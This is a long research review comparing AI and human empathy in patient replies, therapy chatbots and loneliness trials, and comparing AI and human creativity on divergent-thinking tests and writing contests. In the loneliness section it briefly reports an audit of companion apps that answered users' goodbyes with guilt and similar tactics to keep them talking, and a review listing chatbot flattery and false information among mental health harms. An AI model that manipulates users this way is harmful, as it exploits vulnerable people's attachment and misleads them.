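All the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were observers. Some were patients who knew what illness is like, but they judged replies to other people's questions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, describes one such study, in which 64 patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.18 for empathy and the doctors' answers 2.70.

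Studies of recipients have given mixed results. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), participants felt more heard when language models replied about verbal harassment than when human experts did (average ratings of 5.43 and 4.15). The Croatian patients favoured their doctors. Shi and colleagues had people talk for five minutes about an emotional experience with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 or another participant. The AI got better ratings only from people who had asked for an AI. The participants knew what they were talking to, unlike the readers in blind comparisons, and that knowledge alone can lower ratings.

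The rating scales are another weakness. Fourteen of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review used unvalidated measures, often a single question. The other study used the CARE scale, a validated measure of empathy in consultations that runs from 10 to 50. GPT-3.5 scored 1.38 points higher than neurologists, a standardized difference of only 0.15. By the formula above, its reply would be rated more empathetic about 54 times in 100. But that study used only four patient questions and an old model, so it can't show how much the choice of scale matters.

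The models appear to do less well against human writers who know the patient. Professionals answered their own patients with access to the patients' records in only two of the 15 studies. GPT-4 led by 0.48 in one, about half its usual lead, and dermatologists beat GPT-3.5 by 0.99 in the other. In the Croatian study, the doctors were also writing to people they had just examined. Three studies that differ in many other ways are weak evidence, but they fit Frey and Osborne's suggestion that existing relationships protect human work better than brief dealings with strangers do.

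Nearly all of this research also leaves out voices and faces. That matters little for patient portals, where doctors already answer in writing, but it matters more for telephone appointments, which make up about a quarter of GP appointments in Britain. Howcroft and colleagues found no study that compared a voice chatbot with health professionals. In one trial the system read its replies aloud to patients, but the raters saw only transcripts. Shi and colleagues' 28-day study included spoken conversations with AI but had no human partners for comparison.

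Long conversations could also change the ratings. A person who reads only one reply can't see that later replies have the same structure, but Gueorguieva and colleagues expect regular users to notice eventually. A model that remembers earlier conversations might learn to vary its replies for a particular user, though their study did not test this.

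## Does it matter to people whether empathy comes from a human?

Readers in the blind comparisons didn't know who had written each reply. In ordinary life people usually know whether they are talking to a person or a machine, and that knowledge can change how the same words feel.

People care whether empathy comes from a human. They tend to rate a reply as less empathetic if they think an AI wrote it, and they choose a human somewhat more often than an AI when both are free and immediate. But many choose the AI if they would have to wait for the human. In the one therapy trial that varied what patients believed about the source, the belief had no detectable effect on their symptoms. Human company has a clearer advantage in reducing loneliness.

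### The same words under two names

Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of its stated author. They used 65 of the patient questions collected by Ayers and colleagues, along with the replies from doctors and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, December 2022). Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. Some were told that a doctor had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, whether or not this was true. The table gives the average empathy rating for each of the four combinations of actual and stated author.

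| Actual author | Readers told "physician" | Readers told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The label effect is the change in ratings caused by naming a human or an AI as the author. Here the physician label added 0.35 points to ChatGPT's replies and 0.25 to the doctors'. The actual author made a difference of about one point under either label, more than three times the average label effect. Readers preferred ChatGPT's replies even when both sets were labeled correctly (3.30 against 2.58). Trust ratings followed the same pattern.

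In the final sample, 978 readers saw the physician label and only 476 saw the chatbot label. The researchers had excluded people who failed an attention check or misremembered the stated author. If the groups started out equal, these exclusions removed many more readers from the chatbot group, and those who remained may not have been typical.

Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine experiments with 6,282 people for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but half of the participants thought a person had. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than the other participants did. The effect held for short and long replies and for several language models.

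Whether people preferred empathy from a human depended on the kind of empathy the reply expressed. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that replies focused on understanding scored almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. Replies that claimed to care about the person or share their feelings scored higher with the human label. This makes sense, since a text can show understanding but can't prove that its writer feels anything.

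Participants also rated "human" replies lower if they suspected that the writer had used AI. Clients could therefore give a counsellor less credit for being human if they suspect that a model drafts the counsellor's messages.

Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people felt as heard by an AI, Bing Chat, as by a human, even when both were truthfully labeled. Bing Chat's better wording roughly offset the penalty for being labeled as AI.

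### Choosing a human or a machine

People may not turn to the source whose empathy they rate higher. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) offered participants two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". In each round, participants imagined an event, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a deck and read a reply that actually came from that source.

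The first two studies used replies by research assistants and GPT-4o. The third used replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected from selected writers, crisis responders and GPT-4. In the fourth, people described six events from their own lives, chose a source for each, and later received up to two replies, from GPT-4o or from another online participant.

| Study | Participants | Average age | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings, on a 7-point scale |
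|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online participants | 37 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | 19 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | 19 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online participants | 38 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this a paradox because people preferred the source whose replies they liked less. The preference was mild, though. Choosing at random would give 50%, and in the first and fourth studies about a quarter of participants picked the AI most of the time. The AI's lead in the ratings may also be somewhat inflated, because participants rated its replies only when they had picked it.

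In these studies, human replies cost no more than AI replies and arrived just as quickly. Rubin and colleagues instead made people choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. The science magazine Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human, while 60% took the chatbot's reply. Those who chose the AI mainly wanted a quick answer or were curious. It is easy to tell a researcher that you would wait two years, so the share willing to wait is probably below 40% among people who are upset and want an answer right away.

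### Why the source might matter

When a friend gives up half an hour to write a reply, the reader can take this as a sign that they matter to the friend. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait just for a human to read their story, without getting any reply, so better wording can't have been the reason for their choice.

Wenger and colleagues found that participants rated replies higher when the replies seemed to have taken more effort, and in two studies this link was stronger for human replies. Yet participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so human writers don't automatically get credit for effort. Participants may have judged the AI's effort as if a person had written the same text.

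A person can also share a feeling. The psychologist Anat Perry, who led the research by Rubin and colleagues, told Nautilus that when a chatbot claims to feel someone's pain, "it's just faking it". She argues that sharing grief or joy requires having lived through something similar. The label effect for replies about shared feelings fits this view, although it shows only what people believe about chatbots.

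These experiments probably understate how much people prefer replies from somebody they know, because the people who wrote the replies were strangers who would never write again. A friend may ask next week how a funeral went, and may need comforting in turn next year. The experiments also leave out AI companions that remember months of earlier conversations.

### Does the preference fade with use?

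If people dislike AI empathy only because it is new, their preference for humans should weaken over time. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) offers some support for this. In its first experiment, 641 people rated relationship advice written by humans or GPT-4, and the authorship label made no statistically significant difference to any rating. The researchers suggest that people may have become used to AI-written text.

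A simpler explanation may be that people barely noticed the label in the first experiment, since even the instructions were not correctly recalled by 288 of the original 931 participants. The second experiment, with 500 people, supports this. Every page repeated the label next to a picture of a person or a robot, and the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.31 points out of 5 and ratings of shared feeling by 0.33.

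Younger people don't seem to care less than older people whether empathy comes from a human. Festor and colleagues found no effect of age on ratings. Wenger and colleagues gave nearly the same task to adults with an average age of 37 and to students with an average age of 19, and both groups chose the human about 57% of the time.

Some people come to use chatbots more socially. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But another 108 had stopped using the service, and 743 of the original 1,182 participants did not complete the second survey. The increase therefore describes people who kept using chatbots, and it doesn't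 show whether they would choose a chatbot over a person. To find that out, researchers would have to offer the same people the same choice every few months.

### Does therapy work without a human therapist?

A patient may dislike the idea of an AI therapist and still get better with one. The first clinical trial of therapy by generative AI tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 people with depression, anxiety or eating problems used it, while 104 others had no access. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of eating disorders. Users said they trusted and collaborated with Therabot about as much as patients say they do with human therapists.

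The percentages measure how users changed from before the trial, and some users would have improved anyway. Nobody in the trial saw a human therapist for comparison, so the researchers' claim that Therabot did about as well as outpatient therapy relies on other studies. Staff also checked the conversations and were ready to intervene if someone became suicidal.

A larger trial in Israel, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), did include human therapists. It randomly assigned 995 distressed students to 12 weeks with an AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the AI group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. Group therapy therefore appears to have reduced anxiety no more than waiting did. Outperforming a human treatment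 that seems to have had little effect is weaker evidence for the AI than outperforming effective individual therapy would be.

Neither trial shows whether patients' beliefs about the source affect their recovery. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) tested this in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. CBT, or cognitive behavioural therapy, teaches people to question anxious thoughts and gradually face what they fear. Patients worked through nine weekly online modules, with written feedback on their exercises from either a therapist or an OpenAI model (GPT-5.1 for most of the trial). As in the study of doctors' replies, the researchers told some patients the truth about the source and misled others. Another group got the modules without feedback, and one more waited for treatment.

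Before treatment, 49% of the 263 patients said they would prefer human feedback, 13% preferred AI and most of the rest didn't mind. They also expected human feedback to work better. But what the researchers told them about the source of their feedback had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on their bond with whoever wrote it. The actual source made no detectable difference either. On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, patients with AI feedback scored an estimated 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse.

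That interval is too wide to establish that AI feedback is as good as human feedback. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a disadvantage of up to 3.32 points, and the true difference could be larger. Patients who got no feedback also improved about as much as the others, so the improvement may be due more to the modules than to the feedback. Many patients also weren't sure whether to believe the label on their feedback. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those who got AI feedback labeled as human answered 35 on average.

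Human support could still help by keeping people in treatment. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that digital treatments without human guidance can lose 96% of their users. But in the Swedish trial, 48 of 88 patients completed the final assessment in both the human and the AI feedback groups.

Results vary between products, and there are still few trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) included only ten studies, from a search that ran as late as August 2026. One health chatbot did not help with anxiety or depression around childbirth (Shroff, 2026, *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*). A lack of empathy may not be chatbots' main weakness. In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) describes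 research in which chatbots showed plenty of empathy but struggled to adapt therapy techniques to individual users.

### Loneliness and dependence

Being comforted is different from being less lonely. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial there with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with another new student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

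Students were in a better mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did. But only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. They were also the most likely to keep up the habit after the trial.

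The researchers' explanation is that students could support a human partner in return, and did so more often than they supported Sam. People may need to feel useful to somebody as well as cared for. The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley's related explanation, in Fortune (2026), is that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel known by another person. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them separately. Researchers could test them separately with a chatbot that asks users for advice and later reports how it worked out, although users would still know that nobody had benefited.

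The long-term worry is that chatbots replace time spent with other people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term, but also that long-term users grow more disconnected. In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

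Multiplying the two links gives the size of this indirect effect:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Chatbot use one standard deviation more intensive than average was associated with only slightly lower well-being through this route, by about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the pattern could also arise because unhappy people who see few friends turn to chatbots.

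Averages can hide serious harm to a few people. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), users of AI companions describe becoming dependent on them after repeatedly confiding in them, and feeling hurt when the AI's behaviour changed. One user turned to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else, and felt sad about it.

Some companies make it harder for users to end a conversation with an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or similar tactics. These messages kept people talking. But the paper also describes a trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, so companion apps are not necessarily addictive.

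Character.AI has faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it, but lawsuits don't show how common such harm is. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review that listed 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but could not establish how often problems such as flattery and false information occur or how they affect users.

### When a human carer is scarce, slow or expensive

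Whether a preference for humans protects carers' jobs depends on how many people want help and how many carers there are. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If only 40% of them insisted on a human, the share in Rubin and colleagues' waiting experiment, each provider would still have 640 potential patients, far more than one person can treat. While the shortage lasts, therapists could therefore lose most of their potential patients to chatbots and stay fully booked. But a service with just enough clients for its staff would have to cut jobs if 60% left.

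Patients who want a human involved may also need less of that person's time. Hlynsson and colleagues report that written feedback in online CBT usually takes about 20 minutes per patient per week, so a clinician can cover 30 patients in ten hours. In their trial, a psychologist reviewed every AI draft and changed none. If each review took five minutes, the same ten hours would cover 120 patients. The clinic could truthfully tell all of them that a psychologist had approved their feedback, though some might value it less once they knew that an AI had written it.

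The protection is probably weakest for carers who answer strangers' questions in writing, where the wording matters more than who wrote it. It should be stronger for those who know their clients and spend time with them, since people seem to value shared feelings and company more than a well-phrased reply. Even then, it helps only if a carer is available. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author of the UBC study, thinks AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Her trial couldn't test this because its participants were first-year students, who have plenty of other people around them.

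## Do language models beat people on tests of creativity?

In 2013, Frey and Osborne forecast that creative and social work would be safe from automation. Psychologists have tested creativity since the 1960s, and researchers now give many of the same tests to language models.

Good models do about as well as the average person on these tests, and sometimes better, but the most original people still outscore them. Models also repeat themselves and each other far more than people do, which an average score doesn't show. There is little evidence so far that a model with a high score on such a test can create something useful.

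### What the tests measure

A creative idea has to be valuable as well as new, but most creativity tests that researchers give to language models focus on newness. They measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different, unusual ideas from one starting point.

In the Alternative Uses Task, test-takers list uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Using the brick as a paperweight is a more creative answer than building a house with it. Raters or software score the answers, often for originality alone. In some studies, raters instead judge overall creativity, which can include whether the idea would work.

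The Divergent Association Task asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Software scores the first seven valid words by how far apart they are in meaning. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects which other words often appear near it in a huge collection of text. The similarity of two words is close to 1 if people use them in similar contexts, and close to 0 if they have little to do with each other.

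score = 100 × average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of words

Seven words make 21 pairs, but three words are enough to show how the formula works. Jay Olson, the psychologist who devised the task, explains in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "cat" is close to "dog" but further from "thimble". If the similarities were 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and thimble, and 0.12 for dog and thimble, the distances would be 0.20, 0.90 and 0.88. Their average is 0.66, which gives a score of 66. If "galaxy" replaced "dog" and had a similarity of 0.10 to "cat" and 0.05 to "thimble", the distances would be 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and the score would rise to about 92. Real scores mostly fall between 50 and 100.

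This task measures only novelty, because the words don't have to serve any purpose. But it takes a few minutes and needs no human raters, so researchers can give it to very large numbers of people and models.

### The two largest comparisons

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people from English-speaking countries on a creativity test, which each model took 500 times. GPT-4 beat the human average and GeminiPro roughly matched it. Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and four smaller models (Vicuna, Pythia, StableLM and RedPajama) fell below it. The study then added more models, released up to June 2025. Several of these also beat the human average, but none reached the average score of the top-scoring half of people.

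That last result is less bad for the models than it sounds. On a bell curve, the average of the top half lies at about the 79th percentile, so a model can outscore three people in four and still fall below that average. GPT-4 came fairly close, averaging 85.6, higher than 72% of people's scores, when its temperature (a setting that controls how random its word choices are) was turned up. The researchers also picked the top people by their scores on this same test, so some of them probably had a lucky list and would do worse on a second attempt, whereas a model's average includes all its bad lists. But the gap was even wider for the top quarter and top tenth of people, and luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

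*A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers about 10,000 people and close to 200,000 model answers. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in 2026. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) refers to the models only as "various AI platforms". The researchers had collected the model answers by September 2024, so the models are probably from that year or earlier.

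People and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, and the models' only from 70 to 85. In random samples of 1,000 words from each group, people used 577 different words on average and models used 181.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the same kind of repetition. GPT-4 included "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo included "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4% of their lists.

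Asking a model to be more imaginative doesn't reliably help. When Wang and colleagues told models to answer as if they were creative geniuses such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie, the models' scores fell. When repeatedly urged to think more creatively, the models began to give fake answers. Practical advice helped in a study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both improved when told to vary the etymology of their words.

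### Do newer models score higher?

Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the task to 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also asked each model to write plot summaries for 250 existing films, and scored each summary by how far apart its words were in meaning.

They published a formula fitted to the scores instead of an average for each family of models, but the averages follow from it. For Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about 1,000 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the calculation is:

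66.80 + 11.37 × 3 − 2.87 × 3² + 8.38 ≈ 83

The 3 is the logarithm of 1,000, and 8.38 is the adjustment for the Kimi family. The table gives the approximate averages for eight families.

| Models | Unrelated words | Film summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 | 74.0 |
| Mistral 3 (four sizes) | 82 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 and 3.3 | 81 | 72.7 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and 5 | 81 | 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 72.6 |
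| GLM 4.7 Flash, 4.7 and 5.1 | 78 | 73.9 |
| Five OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 | 77 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 75 | 74.0 |
| People | 81 | 72.6 |

On the word task, the models of 2026 are still close to the human average, and some well-known ones are below it. The comparison depends a good deal on which people took part. The 26,585 people in this study averaged 80.9, while those in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) averaged 76.95. The OpenAI models would match the 2024 group but score four points below the people in this study.

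Making models larger helped less and less. According to the formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 8.5 points, going from 10 billion to 100 billion adds 2.8, and the next tenfold increase subtracts 3.0. That decline may not be real, because a curve of this shape has to turn down somewhere. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models for *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) and also found no evidence that models were becoming more creative over time.

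### Equal averages, different spreads

Two groups with the same average can have very different numbers of high scores. Suppose that people and models both average 79 and that their scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 8 for people and 3 for models. A score of 90 is then about 1.4 standard deviations above average for people and 3.7 for models. Out of 10,000 people and 10,000 model answers, about 850 people and one model answer would score above 90.

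This matters to anyone who needs one outstanding idea and can discard the rest. A publisher choosing three of 500 manuscripts, for example, cares little about their average quality.

However, a model can write thousands of answers cheaply, and its user needs to keep only the best. With the numbers above, the best of 1,000 model answers would score about 89 on average, better than about eight people in nine. But the best list from six people would score about the same.

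Extra attempts help less if the answers are very similar. If the models' standard deviation were 1 instead of 3, the best of 1,000 answers would score only about 82. The real scores may be even closer together at the top than the invented ones. With a standard deviation of 3, about 24 of 200,000 answers should score above 90, yet the highest scores from Wang and colleagues' models seem to have been around 85. Models can score higher than that, since GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at a high temperature in the other study.

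Somebody also has to recognise the best answer. That is easy when software can score every list in a fraction of a second, but there is no formula for a good novel or advertising campaign. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Ratings from automated judges, including leading language models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better and was almost as consistent as human peer reviewers. Machines may therefore be able to do more of the selecting, at least in fields where experts have already rated thousands of ideas.

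### What the smaller studies add up to

Most studies of AI creativity are much smaller than these two, and their results conflict. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 outperformed 96% of people at naming unrelated words. Chen and Ding set GPT-4 to always choose the most likely next word, which normally produces the same list every time, so this figure is based on little more than one list.

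Two meta-analyses pooled such studies. *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation* (Biskjaer and de Rooij, 2025) combined 115 comparisons from 17 studies published between January 2022 and January 2025. AI scored slightly higher than people, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI's apparent lead in originality came from a few studies with very large effects.

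*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered 28 studies, 21 of which compared AI with people working alone. In that comparison, people scored 0.05 standard deviations higher than AI, a tiny lead that could easily be due to chance.

The near-zero average difference between people and models depends heavily on the mix of tasks and participants. In Holzner and colleagues' analysis, AI led by 0.86 standard deviations on the Alternative Uses Task and by 1.22 on a task where participants imagine what would happen if, for example, people could fly. People led by 0.72 in creative writing. AI also did better against members of the general public than against academics.

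The result also depends on how the researchers counted. They treated each comparison as a separate experiment, although 52 of the 100 comparisons between AI and people came from a single paper. They checked whether leaving out any one comparison changed the result, but that can't show how much the result depends on that paper. Small studies unfavourable to AI also seemed to be overrepresented. A standard correction for this would change the result to a lead of 0.36 for AI.

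Neither analysis settles how the models of 2026 would do, because most of the evidence comes from GPT-4 and older models.

### When everyone gets the same ideas

Holzner and colleagues also found that people who used AI produced ideas rated 0.27 standard deviations more creative than those of people who worked without it. A larger meta-analysis of 44 studies, *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, also found that people did better with AI than alone.

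But their ideas were less diverse, by 0.86 standard deviations. Suppose 100 students each invent a slogan for the same café. Without help, many write something dull, but the slogans differ. If they all ask a chatbot, most get a better slogan than they would have written, but 30 of them may get nearly the same one, which leaves the café owner with fewer ideas to choose from.

The figure of 0.86 comes from only six experiments in four studies, and it is probably too high. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a statistically significant but small loss of diversity. The loss was larger when the task left less room for different answers. Some results suggested that people's ideas remained more alike even after they stopped using AI.

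Using different chatbots may not help the students avoid the problem much. In a study described by Neuroscience News, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave several creativity tests to people and a broad range of models. The models' answers were repetitive across the Gemini, GPT and Llama families. Developers train these models on much of the same text, which could explain the overlap.

The pattern extends to visual work. *Design Creativity Bench* (Dey, 2026) tested leading models on designing user interfaces, the screens through which people use an app or website. The best model met 99.2% of the requirements in its briefs, compared with 98.0% for human designers. The benchmark also measured how much designs with the same goal differed across types of product, for example between a bank's sign-up page and a toy shop's. Human designs scored 0.902 and the models' designs 0.581. The models matched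 people on value but not on novelty, the two parts of creativity.

These figures describe what models do by default. Evans found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, explored a wider range of scientific hypotheses than models that answer directly. Better models or instructions may therefore reduce the sameness. But even the reasoning models never spontaneously proposed that an effect doesn't exist, as human scientists sometimes do. Evans also analysed 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that the range of ideas shrank after the release of ChatGPT, though other changes in science during those years could have contributed.

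How people use models may also make the problem worse. Brian Uzzi, one of Wang's co-authors, gave the word task to business students, who typically spent about four minutes on their own lists. He reports in Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026) that when they could edit a chatbot's list instead, most stopped after a minute and changed only a few words. They did much better when they asked the chatbot how to approach the task. It suggested choosing ten broad categories, such as science or art, and then one word from each.

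Comparing people who use AI with people who work alone may also overstate the AI's benefit, because any partner might help. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, describes a fairer study from Penn State University, which compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI. Those with an AI produced more ideas, but the pairs produced more diverse ones, and that advantage grew as the work went on. An employer might still prefer the AI, because a second person costs much more than a chatbot.

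### Do the scores predict anything else?

Lists of unrelated words have little value in themselves, but psychologists use the task because people who do well on it tend to be creative in other ways. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues report that scores on the word task correlate with scores on the Alternative Uses Task and on tests of insight, and Zhuo and colleagues cite evidence that divergent thinking predicts real creative achievement. A model may arrive at its words very differently from a person, so the same score may not predict the same things.

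Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, compared language models with a program that picked nouns at random from a dictionary. No family of models beat the program at any temperature. The program can't write a story or design a chair, but it scores well because random words are far apart in meaning, which is all the test rewards. This flaw matters less when people take the test, because they seldom choose words at random.

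Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word. The answers still had to differ from each other, but they also had to relate to the cue, so the test measured appropriateness as well as novelty. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers for "unity" included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller models generally did best on this version. The more advanced models gave words that suited the cue better but were more alike. The researchers suspect that training models to give suitable answers makes their answers less varied, though they didn't test this.

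Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues offer some evidence that the word task reflects creativity in writing. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the word task and at writing poems, film synopses and very short stories. But only three models did the writing, and software scored their texts largely by distance in meaning, as in the word task, so the scores could agree because the measures are similar.

Zhuo and colleagues' results cover more models and look less favourable. The eight families' rankings in the two columns of the table above are almost unrelated (rank correlation of about 0.1, where 1 means the same order). DeepSeek came last at naming unrelated words but practically tied for first on film summaries, while Llama was among the best on words and second to last on summaries. The differences between the summary scores are small, and the models may have remembered existing descriptions of the films. Still,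 if the word task measured a general creative ability in models, the rankings should be more alike.

A better check would compare scores on the word task with the quality of work that people value for its own sake. Researchers could give 20 models the word task, ask each for stories, product ideas and designs, and have experts judge the results blind. If the models with the best word scores also produced the best work, the test would be a quick way to choose between them. Otherwise, an employer would do better to judge samples of the creative work they want.

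## Can AI do the creative work of professionals?

Several groups of researchers have judged creative work itself instead of test scores, and in some fields AI now matches or beats trained professionals.

Expert readers preferred short literary passages by a fine-tuned model to passages by trained writers. In 2026, AI also settled mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. But in mid-2026, AI agents did poorly when they had to plan and carry out a whole research project.

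### Writing in another author's style

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers compete with three language models. Nearly all the writers had finished or were taking an MFA, the highest American degree in creative writing, and some already had contracts with major publishers. Writers and models both had to write 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, from a prompt that described the content. For example, they tried to write a passage from *My Year of Rest and Relaxation* in the style of its author, Ottessa Moshfegh.

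The same 28 writers, along with 131 lay readers, then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models had only instructions and sample passages, the writers preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases. When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI text in 62% of cases. The lay readers preferred the AI text in both conditions.

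Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had earlier described what seems to be the same contest, with 516 general readers. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers fine-tuned only the first, on the works of 30 of the authors. They report odds ratios, which are easier to read as percentages. If readers pick the AI text in a share p of the pairs, then:

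odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The experts' odds ratio for writing quality after fine-tuning was 1.87. Its square root is about 1.37, so p is 1.37/2.37, or 58%. The table converts the other results the same way.

| Readers | Question | AI chosen, prompting only | AI chosen, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
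| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The experts' percentages differ somewhat between the two papers, but both show the same reversal. Since the experts are probably the same people, the second paper isn't independent confirmation of the first.

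Fine-tuning seems to have helped by removing habits that experts dislike. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned one. Before fine-tuning, the more strongly Pangram identified a passage as AI-written, the less experts (but not general readers) liked it, partly because such passages contained more clichés.

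To explain their choices, lay readers mentioned flow and clarity, while the experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives. Lay readers hardly agreed with each other about quality (0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed more, scoring 0.41 for the prompted models' passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. Preference training may explain why lay readers liked even the prompted models' writing.

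### What imitation shows about originality

The experiment left out two of the hardest parts of writing a book, because Moshfegh had already developed her voice and the prompt supplied the events. The fine-tuned model still had to choose words and images for a new passage, and it did this better than professional writers. In Boden's terms, it explored an established style, as most professional artists do.

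The contest may have understated the human writers' ability. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fabula*, a study of a story-writing tool, that writers see imitation as contrived because they mainly want to find their own voice. The model also had the advantage of training on everything published by the author being imitated. A contest in which the writers wrote as themselves would be a better test of originality, though it isn't obvious which books the model should then train on.

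Length is another limitation. A 450-word passage needs no plot, and Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models couldn't yet keep a story coherent over many thousands of words without human help. They put the median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words at $81, about 0.3% of what their writers would charge for a novel. That figure excludes the work of turning the raw output into a publishable book.

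### What changes when people know that AI made it

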